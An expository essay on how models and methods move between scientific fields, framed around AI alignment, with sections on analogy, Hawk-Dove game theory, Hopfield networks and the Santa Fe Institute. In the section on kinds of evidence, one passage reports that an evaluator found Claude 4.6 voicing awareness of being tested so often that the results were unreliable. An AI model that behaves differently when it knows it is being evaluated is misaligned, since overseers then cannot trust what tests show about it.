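# Interdisciplinary Institutes and the Use of Other Fields in AI Alignment

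## Alignment, interdisciplinary institutes and what counts as a lasting transfer

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and on checking that they do. This young field takes many of its ideas from older ones, such as economics, neuroscience, physics and biology. Scientists and charitable foundations have organised such exchanges for about a century. Between the world wars, as Klein recounts in *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity* (2017), the Social Science Research Council and the University of Chicago encouraged work across the social sciences. That work produced a few hybrid fields, such as social psychology, but left the traditional academic structures intact. After 1945 the behavioural science movement tried to reorganise the whole study of society. Some ideas that crossed between fields became everyday tools in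 their new field, while others contributed little more than vocabulary. Attempts to bring auction theory or statistical physics into alignment could have either result.

### Alignment research and neural networks

Researchers use the word "alignment" in more than one way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces many disagreements to the question of what researchers are trying to align. On one common view, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it, so better alignment means better task performance. Another problem is whose intentions should count. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI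 Alignment* (2026) examines 94 alignment papers using a rubric from anthropology, philosophy and other social sciences, and argues that the field has not sufficiently examined what human values are.

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. The units are called "neurons" because the design is loosely inspired by the brain (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a result. Large models have billions of weights.

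Training sets a network's weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. In post-training, they refine the result, often by rewarding outputs that human judges prefer and penalising the rest.

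Developers don't write a model's behaviour as a list of rules, so they have to discover it by testing the trained model or through interpretability, which is research that explains a trained network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model may do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. Human judges have limited attention and systematic biases, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* notes that the resulting errors can enter the training signal.

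Other sciences have studied problems that look much like these. Economists have long studied incentives, psychologists errors in human judgment, and engineers how to control machines that face disturbances. AI has less theory of its own to draw on. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, writes that frontier AI development "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a similar reason for supporting mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists alongside computer scientists.

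These claims come from funders explaining their grants, and a topic shared with another field only gives a researcher a reason to look there. The older theories describe people, animals or machines that differ from AI models in ways that may matter. For example, a developer can build an AI system to forget on purpose, but an economist designing incentives for employees can't make them forget. UK AISI funds a project that studies this difference.

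### Disciplines and how researchers combine them

Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, lists six characteristics of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge about it, theories that organise that knowledge, a technical language, research methods, and an institutional presence in the form of university subjects, departments and professional associations. Krishnan suggests that the institutional presence may be the most crucial, because it lets a discipline train its own successors. Few fields have all six. English literature, for example, lacks both a unifying method and a stable object but is still considered a discipline. Alignment research has an object and a growing technical language, but its researchers still dispute the meaning of its central term.

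Much work labelled "interdisciplinary" only places disciplines side by side. This is usually called multidisciplinary work, and Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, compare it to a mosaic in which every tile remains recognisable. An archaeologist who asks a geologist to date a layer of soil is working this way. Interdisciplinary work, in the stricter sense, combines the methods or concepts of two or more fields into something that none of them had before. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) cites string theory as an example, because its questions have led to new insights for both mathematicians and physicists.

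Klein cites the historian Harvey Graff, who finds the endless typologies of interdisciplinarity unhelpful but still relies on the distinction between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work. That distinction is worth keeping because a conference can bring together speakers from ten fields without changing how any of them works. Sharing a tool does not necessarily make work interdisciplinary either. The psychologist Heinz Heckhausen, whom Klein also discusses, used the term "pseudo" interdisciplinarity for the idea that sharing mathematical models is enough.

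Combining fields also requires expert command of at least one field's methods and established results. The National Academies committee found that successful interdisciplinary researchers combine this depth with breadth, but it acknowledged that social scientists had not yet fully explained what makes such research succeed.

### Institutes, conferences and fellowships

Interdisciplinary organisations differ mostly in how long people stay. A resident institute employs researchers from many fields in one place for years. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed microwave radar during the Second World War, was a large example. A visiting institute has a small permanent group and hosts most of its scientists for limited stays, as the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico has done since the 1980s. In a conference series, such as the Macy conferences on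 cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in animals and machines), mostly the same people meet repeatedly.

A foundation programme supplies money and occasions to meet, and leaves researchers in their home departments. Russo reported in *Interdisciplinary study needs* that the National Academies Keck Futures Initiative was to run for 15 years on a $40 million grant. The Keck Foundation also sponsored the National Academies report of 2005, so that committee was hardly disinterested. A fellowship pays individuals to spend a fixed period on another field's problems. In alignment, for example, the PIBBSS fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as evolutionary biology with AI safety mentors for three months.

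*The Organization of Interdisciplinary Research* (Siedlok and Hibbert, 2014) classifies interdisciplinary research by the durability of its setting and the type of knowledge integration involved. A short meeting can be enough for some types. Synthesis centres, for example, bring together groups of about five to fifteen people for several days to combine existing data and theories, and Hackett and colleagues write that these groups do in days what takes others months or years. This claim is based partly on Hackett and Parker's own earlier studies of such groups, and it concerns how quickly a group produces joint work, not whether a whole field adopts a method.

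### Lasting transfer, metaphor and rejected claim

A borrowed framework is a set of concepts, models or methods that researchers take from one field, the source field, to work on a problem in another, the receiving field. Borrowing a framework can end in three ways.

| Outcome | What the receiving field gets | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting transfer | A framework that people there still use to get results they could not easily get without it | Researchers with no tie to the original exchange use it in their methods; giving it up would cost them results |
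| Metaphor | Words and images, but no calculation, measurement or testable prediction | The terms turn up in titles and introductions; a paper's results would survive if an editor deleted them |
| Rejected claim | A statement definite enough to test, which then fails the test | Published contrary results; specialists stop relying on the claim |

X-ray crystallography in biology is a clear example of a lasting transfer. Biologists took the technique from the physical sciences to work out the structure of molecules, and the National Academies report uses it to illustrate borrowing so extensive that people forget where a method came from. Heckhausen made a similar distinction in the 1970s. In Klein's summary, the relationship between two disciplines is "auxiliary" if the borrowing brings no significant change in practice and "supplementary" if it creates an enduring dependence. The use of psychological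 tests in education is supplementary.

Metaphors are harder to judge, because a good one can suggest good questions. Social scientists have described society as a machine, an organism, a drama and a game. The metaphor "society is a game" becomes a model, which can be wrong, only when someone writes down the players, the moves open to each and what each stands to gain, and then works out what they will do.

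Suppose a physicist borrows the mathematics of freezing water to predict how much training data a network needs before it suddenly masters a task. If networks trained on that amount show no jump, other researchers can reject the claim, and they have still learned more than a metaphor would have taught them. The failure counts only against this use of the framework, not against everything else physics might offer. The same mathematics may work on a different problem, and researchers may keep using its vocabulary loosely long after the prediction has failed.

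### Survival, fame and citations as signs of success

Simpler measures, such as whether an institute still exists or how often people cite its papers, can mislead. Survival depends on more than the quality of an institute's ideas. According to Hackett and colleagues, new scientific movements succeed when they secure resources, attract high-status intellectuals and present their work in ways that appeal to others in the field. Successful institutes also close. The Radiation Laboratory, which was responsible for almost half the radar deployed in the Second World War, closed when the war ended in 1945.

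Well-known findings may be less reliable than obscure ones. The economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied three large projects that repeated published experiments, and found that papers whose results held up had, on average, 153 fewer citations than papers whose results did not. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* reports their suggestion that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a finding is interesting. Interesting findings also get more coverage, "but that does not make them true", as Gneezy put it in the Times of San Diego. Frameworks from distant fields are often interesting in the same way, so the warning probably applies to them too.

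Citation counts can overstate or understate success. They understate it when an idea becomes so well known that scientists stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". In *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) used machine learning on the full text of papers to find passages that credit a discovery without citing its publication. For influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumbered ordinary ones.

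The evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept that crossed from game theory into biology, shows the same effect. It is a pattern of behaviour that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population follows it. For *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain (2012) collected 1,040 articles that use the phrase, 72% of them in life-science journals. According to the articles' database records, the share that did not cite the concept's original publications peaked at 62% in 2002. The share was lower when McCain read the passages themselves and also counted indirect citations, so the size of the effect depends partly on the method. Still, measuring this transfer by citations alone would have missed much of it.

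Citation counts can also stay high after a claim has failed to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers whose findings other researchers could not reproduce. Failed replication was associated with an average fall in citations of only 14% over 14 years, though the decline grew with time. Reproducibility seems to matter more in some other fields. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models had a citation advantage of about 30% between 2013 and 2020. Citations therefore give some indication of quality, but someone has to read the citing papers to find out whether their results depend on the borrowed framework.

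### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories are the best source on how transfers happen, because a historian can follow an idea from one person to another and see what had to change before it worked in its new field. But historians usually choose cases after the outcome is known, and participants' memories change to fit it. German's *Conception to birth*, a history that the Santa Fe Institute itself published, includes a correction of this sort. The physicist David Pines, one of the founders, objects that recent accounts exaggerate the group's unhappiness with universities: "We weren't disillusioned," he says. Historians also write more about famous successes than quiet failures, which makes it hard to tell what the successes did differently.

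Statistical comparisons of many organisations or papers include failures as well as successes, but they establish only association. For instance, researchers in fields with strong internal agreement collaborate more, and those fields also receive more funding. If an analyst found that collaborative fields produce more discoveries, that finding alone would not show whether collaboration, agreement or funding was responsible.

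Experiments address this problem directly. If an organiser randomly chooses which scientists meet, later differences between the groups must come from the meeting or from chance. However, experiments have a short horizon. An experimenter can count joint grant applications or papers within a few years, but a lasting transfer may take decades to become visible.

Technical tests are narrower and measure whether a borrowed framework works on an actual AI system. A researcher uses the framework to predict or change a network's behaviour, then compares the result with what simpler methods achieve. Institutional history cannot replace this step. However, results on today's models may not hold for later ones, and good performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in use, a discrepancy that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Some models can also recognise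 a test and behave differently during it. Casper and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

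## How a model or method moves from one field to another

Every borrowed framework depends on an analogy, a claim that two subjects are alike in some respect that matters. For example, a physicist who treats the molecules of a gas as tiny billiard balls has to decide which facts about the balls also hold for the molecules. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how scientists make these decisions.

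### Analogies and what they carry over

The philosopher Mary Hesse divided the facts about a source into three groups, building on terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the fact that balls and molecules both move and collide, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the colours of the balls. New ideas come from the neutral analogy, which covers everything scientists know about the balls but have not yet confirmed or ruled out for molecules. In a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse writes that one of the main functions of an analogy is to suggest extensions of a theory, because scientists know more about the analogue than about the subject.

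Benjamin Franklin reasoned this way in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, but Franklin did not know whether it attracted lightning, so he called for an experiment to find out.

Hesse required more of an analogy than a long list of similarities. The two subjects had to share observable properties, those properties had to be causally connected to the predicted one, and the new subject could not already be known to lack an essential property of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* considers these conditions an advance but too restrictive. Franklin's argument was a good one, yet he knew of no causal connection between his twelve properties and the attraction of points. The last condition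 can also exclude useful analogies. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. This made the analogy unacceptable by Hesse's standard, but the analogy had helped produce the equation for heat conduction, which is still in use.

Merely counting similarities works even less well. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference.

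The psychologist Dedre Gentner studied how people understand analogies. In her account, called structure mapping, people carry over the relations between things and discard their surface features. Her example in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) is the comparison of an atom with the solar system. Listeners discard the fact that the sun is yellow but keep the facts that it attracts the planets and that the planets revolve around it. They also discard some relations. The sun is hotter and more massive than a planet, but only "more massive than" carries over to the atom, because mass, attraction, distance and orbit depend on one another. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations "systematicity".

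A systematic analogy can still be wrong. The comparison between an atom and the solar system is about as systematic as an analogy can be, but electrons do not circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple organisms might live on Mars. Present-day Mars is a more systematic match than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer and less like Antarctica. But ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold hinders life.

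### Templates

Much of what moves between fields is mathematics. The philosopher Paul Humphreys noticed that the quantitative sciences use few equations to cover a very wide range of subjects, and he calls these reusable equations and methods "computational templates". Newton's second law, F = ma, is too general to solve until someone specifies the force. For a spring, the force is −kx, where x is how far the spring has stretched and k is its stiffness. This gives −kx = ma, which anyone with basic calculus can solve. The same equation describes many things that oscillate, but a user still has to measure k for each one.

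Humphreys thinks the most important feature of such a template is that researchers can solve it. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014), in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*, argue that this explains too little, because researchers would have no reason to try an equation on a new subject without a general idea of what sort of thing it describes. They call the mathematics together with this idea a "model template".

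The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that researchers match a template to a new subject by seeing resemblances, which they learn to do from worked examples. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, replies that in some cases they can state every step, without relying on similarity or tacit knowledge. Other people can then check the assumptions one at a time. The use of game theory in biology is simple enough to set out like this.

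### Game theory in evolutionary biology

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s for rational human players. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table showing what each player gets from every combination of choices.

Male snakes of some species wrestle without biting, and many other animals also fight in ways that limit injury. Biologists were puzzled that animals that fought without restraint had not taken over, since they should win more often and leave more offspring. George Price wrote a paper on the subject, and *Nature* sent it to John Maynard Smith to review. Price never resubmitted it, and Maynard Smith suggested that they work together. Their joint paper, "The Logic of Animal Conflict", appeared in 1973. It relied on computer simulation, but the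 later Hawk-Dove game demonstrates the same point using only algebra.

Two animals compete for a prize worth 4 extra offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which means 6 fewer offspring. A dove makes threatening displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6, so each gets ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, each wins half the time without injury, for an average of 2.

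| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 4 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. The average payoffs are then:

- for a hawk, −1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 5p
- for a dove, 0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 2p

Hawks and doves have the same average payoff when 4 − 5p = 2 − 2p, where p is the share of hawks, which gives p = 2/3. If half the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 1.5 and a dove 1, so hawks leave more offspring and their share grows. If 80% are hawks, a hawk averages 0 and a dove 0.4, so the share of hawks falls. The population therefore returns to two-thirds hawks from either side.

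The same proportion is stable if every animal behaves as a hawk in two-thirds of its fights. Suppose a rare mutant behaves as a hawk with some other probability, q. The mutant does as well against ordinary animals as they do against each other, but an ordinary animal does better against a mutant than another mutant would, by 3(2/3 − q)². This is positive for every q except 2/3, so no mutant can spread. The mixture is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, the concept whose citations McCain counted.

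A classical game theorist would also get 2/3 from this table, but would assume that both players know the payoffs, reason about each other and choose what is best for themselves. Maynard Smith and Price replaced rational choice with differential reproduction, so payoffs count offspring and each animal inherits its strategy. Whichever strategy earns more becomes more common, until neither has an advantage. This result depends on inheritance and on payoffs that accurately measure reproduction, but the animals don't have to understand anything. It also differs from what a sensible group would choose, since the average payoff at the stable point is 2/3, whereas a population of only doves would average 2.

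The result is also specific enough to be proved wrong. Whenever the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize, the stable share of hawks equals the prize's value divided by that loss. Doubling the loss to 12 would cut the share to one-third, and if the loss were less than the prize's value of 4, hawks would take over completely.

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange*, shows that biologists took little from game theory. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had tried to import more of it in 1961. He treated whole populations as players against nature and kept a classical solution rule, under which a player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but few biologists followed him. Maynard Smith wanted "mainly the concept of payoff-matrix" and made several mistakes about the rest. Grüne-Yanoff finds no evidence that he or Price had read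 John Nash, whose idea of equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone) is closely related to theirs. In this history, the researchers who knew classical game theory best had the least influence on how biologists used it.

Ignorance of the source field is unlikely to lead to success by itself, though. These biologists knew their own field deeply. W. D. Hamilton, another pioneer, drew on a list of 22 parasitic species, many of which he had apparently observed himself. The biologists knew which parts of the theory did not suit animals and built replacements.

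In the 1980s, economists borrowed the biologists' version back and changed much less. They knew the biological literature in detail and hoped it would solve their own problems. Classical games often had too many equilibria, and the theory required implausibly clever players. A 1986 proof that every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium seemed to let economists keep their results and drop the assumption of clever players. But people do not inherit their business strategies, and many economists wrote of "cultural selection" without investigating how it worked. Robert Sugden was an exception, and replaced reproduction with learning from experience. Larry Samuelson's warning that economists "must do more than simply borrow techniques from biologists" came only in 1997.

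Grüne-Yanoff concludes that philosophers' usual ideas about unifying the sciences do not describe exchanges like these. In *Evolutionary Game Theory and Interdisciplinary Integration*, Veit (2023) disagrees and considers the theory a genuine integration of economics and biology. They disagree about what the two fields now share, but neither doubts that biologists gained a working tool.

### From magnets to the Hopfield network

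The physicist John Hopfield kept more of the original mathematics when he moved a model of magnetism into neuroscience in 1982. It came from the Ising model of the 1920s, which represents a magnet as a collection of tiny atomic magnets that point up or down and influence their neighbours. In a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material, some pairs of these tiny magnets tend to align while others tend to point in opposite directions. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick modelled this in the 1970s by letting every tiny magnet interact with every other. The energy of the whole system is:

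E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of different magnets, i and j, and the ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. Hopfield used the same formula for associative memory, the ability to recall a whole pattern from part of it.

| Symbol | In a magnet | In Hopfield's network |
|---|---|---|
| Sᵢ | Direction of tiny magnet i: +1 for up, −1 for down | State of neuron i: +1 for active, −1 for inactive (Hopfield wrote 0 for inactive) |
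| Jᵢⱼ | How strongly magnets i and j interact, and whether they tend to align or oppose | Strength of the connection between neurons i and j, which depends on the stored patterns |
| E | Physical energy | A number that never rises as the neurons update; it does not measure energy use in a brain |
| A low point of E | A stable arrangement of the magnets | A stored memory |

The network stores a pattern by making connections positive between neurons in the same state and negative between neurons in opposite states. With four neurons and the single pattern +1, +1, −1, −1, each connection is +1 or −1. If the network starts with the last neuron wrong, in the state +1, +1, −1, +1, the other three neurons each send that neuron a signal of −1. Their total, −3, is negative, so the neuron switches to −1. E drops from 0 to −6, and the network has recovered the pattern.

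If the connections are symmetric, meaning that neuron i affects j exactly as much as j affects i, an update of this kind can never raise E, so the network must settle. Connections in a real brain need not be symmetric. Knuuttila and Loettgers also point out that the updating rule does not realistically describe biological networks.

B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley had made the comparison before Hopfield. In 1954 they suggested that neurons, like atoms, might have unexpected properties that arise entirely from their interactions. Hopfield's version went further partly because he drew on spin glasses. An ordinary Ising magnet has at most two low points in its energy, so it could store only two patterns, while a spin glass has a great many. He also added the updating rule because he wanted to know how a network reaches a memory, which physicists' usual methods did not explain.

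Hopfield borrowed the spin-glass model while physicists were still arguing over whether a key method for solving it produced real results or mathematical artefacts. This is Knuuttila and Loettgers' best evidence that a model's move to another field doesn't depend only on whether it can be solved. Hopfield used the general idea that many simple interacting parts can produce organised behaviour to decide where to apply the model. In *Magnetized Memories*, Knuuttila and Loettgers write that the model has since been applied in computer science and the study of financial markets.

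### Cooperation without a shared theory

Hopfield and Maynard Smith could each do much of the translation themselves. A large project needs many specialists, who may never learn one another's theories. The historian Peter Galison studied the physicists and engineers who developed particle detectors and radar, and in *Image and Logic* (1997) he called their meeting places "trading zones". He compared them to peoples who trade goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean. Such peoples often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trade that can later grow into a full language. Similarly, a physicist and a radio engineer at the Radiation Laboratory could agree on what a component did to a signal without sharing a theory of the electromagnetic field inside it.

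The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer gave a different explanation in 1989, based on the early history of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Trappers supplied animals for money, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and habitat. Grinnell gave collectors standard methods for recording where and when they had caught each animal, so the specimens were useful to him even if a collector had no interest in his theories. The specimens were what Star and Griesemer call "boundary objects", which each group can use in its own way but which stay recognisably the same from group to group.

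Both accounts explain how people finish a joint project, which they can do without a lasting transfer between fields. The trappers, for example, did not become zoologists. But sometimes the common object is itself a method. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who worked with Hamilton on the evolution of cooperation, says game theory helps collaborators make progress because both social scientists and biologists learn it (Axelrod, in *Collaboration and the Evolution of Disciplines*).

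### Scientific imperialism

Researchers sometimes apply their field's theories to another field's subject with little cooperation between the two. Critics call this "scientific imperialism", and economics is the usual example. Some economists accept the label. Edward Lazear's article "Economic Imperialism" (2000) celebrates economists' work on crime, the family, religion and war, and credits the success of economics to its formal and testable style.

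The philosopher John Dupré objects that imperialists apply a good idea far beyond the subjects it can help explain. A model of marriage as a market may capture some choices well, but its users can easily start to treat whatever it omits as unimportant. They may also ignore what sociologists already know about marriage, particularly if economists have more prestige and money. People in the source field may object too. Claude Shannon, for example, warned other disciplines against using information theory carelessly.

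One reply is that scientists are supposed to extend their theories, as Newton did when he explained the motion of the planets with the same laws as falling objects on Earth. The philosopher Uskali Mäki takes roughly this view and judges each expansion on its merits, including whether the newly connected phenomena really have something in common or can just be derived in the same way.

A second reply is that the receiving field often starts the exchange. Grüne-Yanoff found no imperialism in the history of evolutionary game theory, because biologists imported game theory themselves and economists later imported the evolutionary version. This is a fair answer to the complaint about power, but it doesn't settle the complaint about overreach, because the economists chose to borrow and still ended up with biological assumptions that suited people badly.

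By Axelrod's test, outsiders can bring any tools they like if at least one discipline already accepts the problem and they make progress in terms its members understand. Hamilton, for instance, thought sexual reproduction evolved as a defence against parasites, because it makes offspring look unfamiliar to them, but he could not do the mathematics for more than about three traits. Axelrod knew of genetic algorithms, a computer search method inspired by evolution, which could handle 70 traits. Biologists already considered the existence of sex a serious puzzle, so they had a reason to care about the answer.

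### Whether a mapping is true

Theories of transfer can show where a comparison might lead and what it assumes, but neither they nor a good mathematical fit can establish that the assumptions are true of a particular subject. Biologists and economists both use the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage. In the game above, the hawks' share, p, changes at the rate p(1 − p)(2 − 3p). Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argues that the two fields reach this equation through such different simplifications that it can't represent a common causal structure. If he is right, an economist would learn very little about firms from a successful test on wasps.

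The Ising model has a similar limit. Physicists can explain why it works for fluids as well as magnets. Close to certain abrupt changes, such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron, most microscopic details stop affecting the overall behaviour. Some physicists have also used it to model segregated neighbourhoods, with the up and down states standing for two ethnic groups and temperature for tolerance. The model produces segregation, but there is no comparable argument that the details of people's lives stop affecting the overall pattern.

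Biologists have tested their own mapping by studying animals. In 1976 Richard Dawkins wrote that they knew too little to put realistic numbers in the payoff matrix, but by 1989 he could report measurements from digger wasps. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *New Study Calls for a Rethink of Cooperation in Biology* (2025), traditional models fall short because they ignore differences in how fast organisms naturally grow. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, if doves have an extra half an offspring on average for reasons unrelated to fighting, their payoff becomes 2.5 − 2p, and the stable share of hawks falls from two-thirds to one-half. The algebra is correct in both versions, so a biologist has to count real offspring to find out which one applies.

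## The Santa Fe Institute from 1984 to the present

If one set of equations can describe both magnets and memory, a single theory might also cover cells, markets and cities. In 1984 a group of scientists, most of them senior physicists from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, founded the Santa Fe Institute to look for theories of this kind. They never found a general theory, but the institute has lasted for more than forty years, so researchers elsewhere have had time to test much of its work.

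### Choosing a subject

George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, led the group. German traces the idea to a 1956 talk on entropy and human society that Cowan gave to intellectuals in Aspen, Colorado, who disliked it. In the early 1980s he sat on the White House Science Council. Its distinguished specialists often struggled with broad social problems, according to *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001), a working paper for a Harvard project on interdisciplinary research. In 1982 Cowan began holding weekly discussions at Los Alamos about a new kind of institute.

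The founders agreed on little except that computers could bring disciplines together. The sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni, who has studied the institute's archives and interviewed many of its scientists, reports in *Complexity sciences* (2021) that the founders disagreed about its size, its scope and even its topic. Some wanted to study artificial intelligence, others cognition or the life sciences. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate and co-discoverer of quarks, thought the proposals too modest and wanted a grand synthesis on the scale of plate tectonics or biological evolution.

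The physicist Herb Anderson suggested choosing people before topics. The founders invited leading scientists to two workshops in the autumn of 1984, and about 90% accepted. The founders asked them what interested them, and several described simple parts that together behave in ways that are hard to predict from the parts alone. The founders called this subject "complexity" and left the term vague so that many sciences would fit. The vagueness helped with recruitment and fundraising but made the institute's central claims hard to test. By the mid-1990s the physicist Seth Lloyd had listed at least 31 definitions of complexity.

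### A small institute of visitors

Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent of Complexity Sciences* (Li Vigni, 2025) describes a 1984 plan that set aside $80 million for forty professorships, $60 million for a hundred more scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. In 1985 the institute's entire budget was $83,000. Over the next two years, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation each agreed to give $250,000 a year, and the institute rented a former convent.

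Because the institute had so little money, it kept a small staff and invited many outside researchers. In 1995 it had six full-time researchers, plus 50 "external faculty" who worked elsewhere. When Dillon visited in 2001, it had about 15 full-time scientists, more than 100 visitors a year and no tenured posts. Officemates had to work on different problems or be at different career stages. The institute also held "integrative workshops", where two to three dozen people met for a week or two. Everyone gave a talk, and then the group looked for connections between the talks.

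Mark Newman, a physicist who studied social networks at the institute, told Dillon that he entered a new field by reading its main texts on one narrow topic until he knew enough to attract a specialist as a collaborator. In his case the specialist was a sociologist, who could warn him about dead ends and problems that sociologists had already solved. James Crutchfield, who did part of his work on computational mechanics, a theory of pattern, at the institute, looked for biologists who already liked theory rather than trying to convert the others.

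Ideas often moved between fields in only one direction. Ricard Solé, trained in both physics and biology, said physics helped him greatly with biological questions, while biology had hardly changed how he did physics. Dillon heard very few complaints, but he interviewed only 12 people, all insiders, at an institute his project had chosen for its reputation. Some interviewees missed the intimacy of earlier years. The sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth considered small size an advantage in research organisations, but it was hard to maintain.

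### Why the work stayed on computers

Almost none of the institutes that follow the Santa Fe model have laboratories. Their members usually explain that the equations of complex systems are too hard to solve by hand, so these systems can be studied only with computers. Li Vigni replies that other researchers have long studied ecosystems and cities without relying on simulation alone. He attributes the lack of laboratories to the founders' training in physics, a shortage of money and a dispute with neighbours.

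In 1993 the institute wanted to buy a house in a residential area in the hills outside Santa Fe. Residents worried about traffic and about who might buy the building if the institute ran out of money. The city allowed the purchase but banned laboratories. Bruce Abell, the institute's vice-president, assured officials that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers".

The ban probably mattered less than the other two causes, because it came nine years after the founding, when the institute still had no laboratories. Gell-Mann had wanted some experiments on site, but even he expected an emphasis on theory at first, and the founders never raised enough money to pay for more. Daniel Stein, a physicist who worked there in the 1980s, suspects that the new house only ended a debate that lack of money had nearly settled. As a result, the institute needed little beyond offices,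 computers and travel money, so others could copy it cheaply.

### The general theory and Horgan's criticism

Until the mid-1990s the institute sought a general theory of complex adaptive systems. The computer scientist John Holland used this term for economies, immune systems, embryos and other systems whose many parts adapt. He expected the same principles to govern all of them and hoped they would help with problems as different as trade balances and AIDS.

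The science journalist John Horgan (1995) attacked this ambition in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, an article in *Scientific American*. He got much of his best material from people close to the institute. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist on its board, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which a researcher notices that a simulation looks like something in nature and at once treats it as a model of that thing. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the institute, said she did not know what a unified theory would even mean. John Maynard Smith, who had helped bring game theory into biology and had visited the institute twice, called artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in computer programs) "basically a fact-free science". Maynard Smith was talking only about artificial life in Horgan's text, though Li Vigni's 2021 article presents "fact-free" as a verdict on the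 whole institute.

Horgan also identified a bad argument behind much of the work, which is that simple rules must underlie the world's complicated patterns because simple rules can produce such patterns on a computer. The conclusion doesn't follow, because complicated causes can produce them too. Another of his arguments is weaker. He cited the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues, who hold that nobody can prove a computer model of a natural system true because our knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That is equally true of weather models, yet forecasters still test theirs every day by comparing forecasts with the actual weather.

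According to Li Vigni, the article led the institute to remove some people and officially abandon the general theory. Mitchell's remark suggests that some of the institute's own scientists had already given up on the idea, so Horgan may only have hastened its abandonment. Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president soon afterwards, told Dillon that many of the accusations were off target, but admitted that some of her scientists had answered specific questions with "hand-waving". In 1996 the institute announced that it would give special consideration to postdoctoral applicants who planned experiments or data collection elsewhere. Its researchers turned to narrower theories that still crossed disciplines, on subjects such as contagion, ageing, animal metabolism and the growth of cities.

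### A discipline or a platform

Of the 115 complexity scientists Li Vigni interviewed, only six still believed in a discipline of complexity, and five of those six made a career of building its institutions. The study drew on 198 interviews with 170 people in all, as well as archives and visits to about a dozen laboratories. The field has few textbooks or doctoral programmes of its own. Young researchers who spend time in it can have trouble finding a permanent job, because physics departments want proof that their work contains enough physics. Complexity therefore lacks the characteristic that, by Krishnan's criteria, lets a discipline train its successors.

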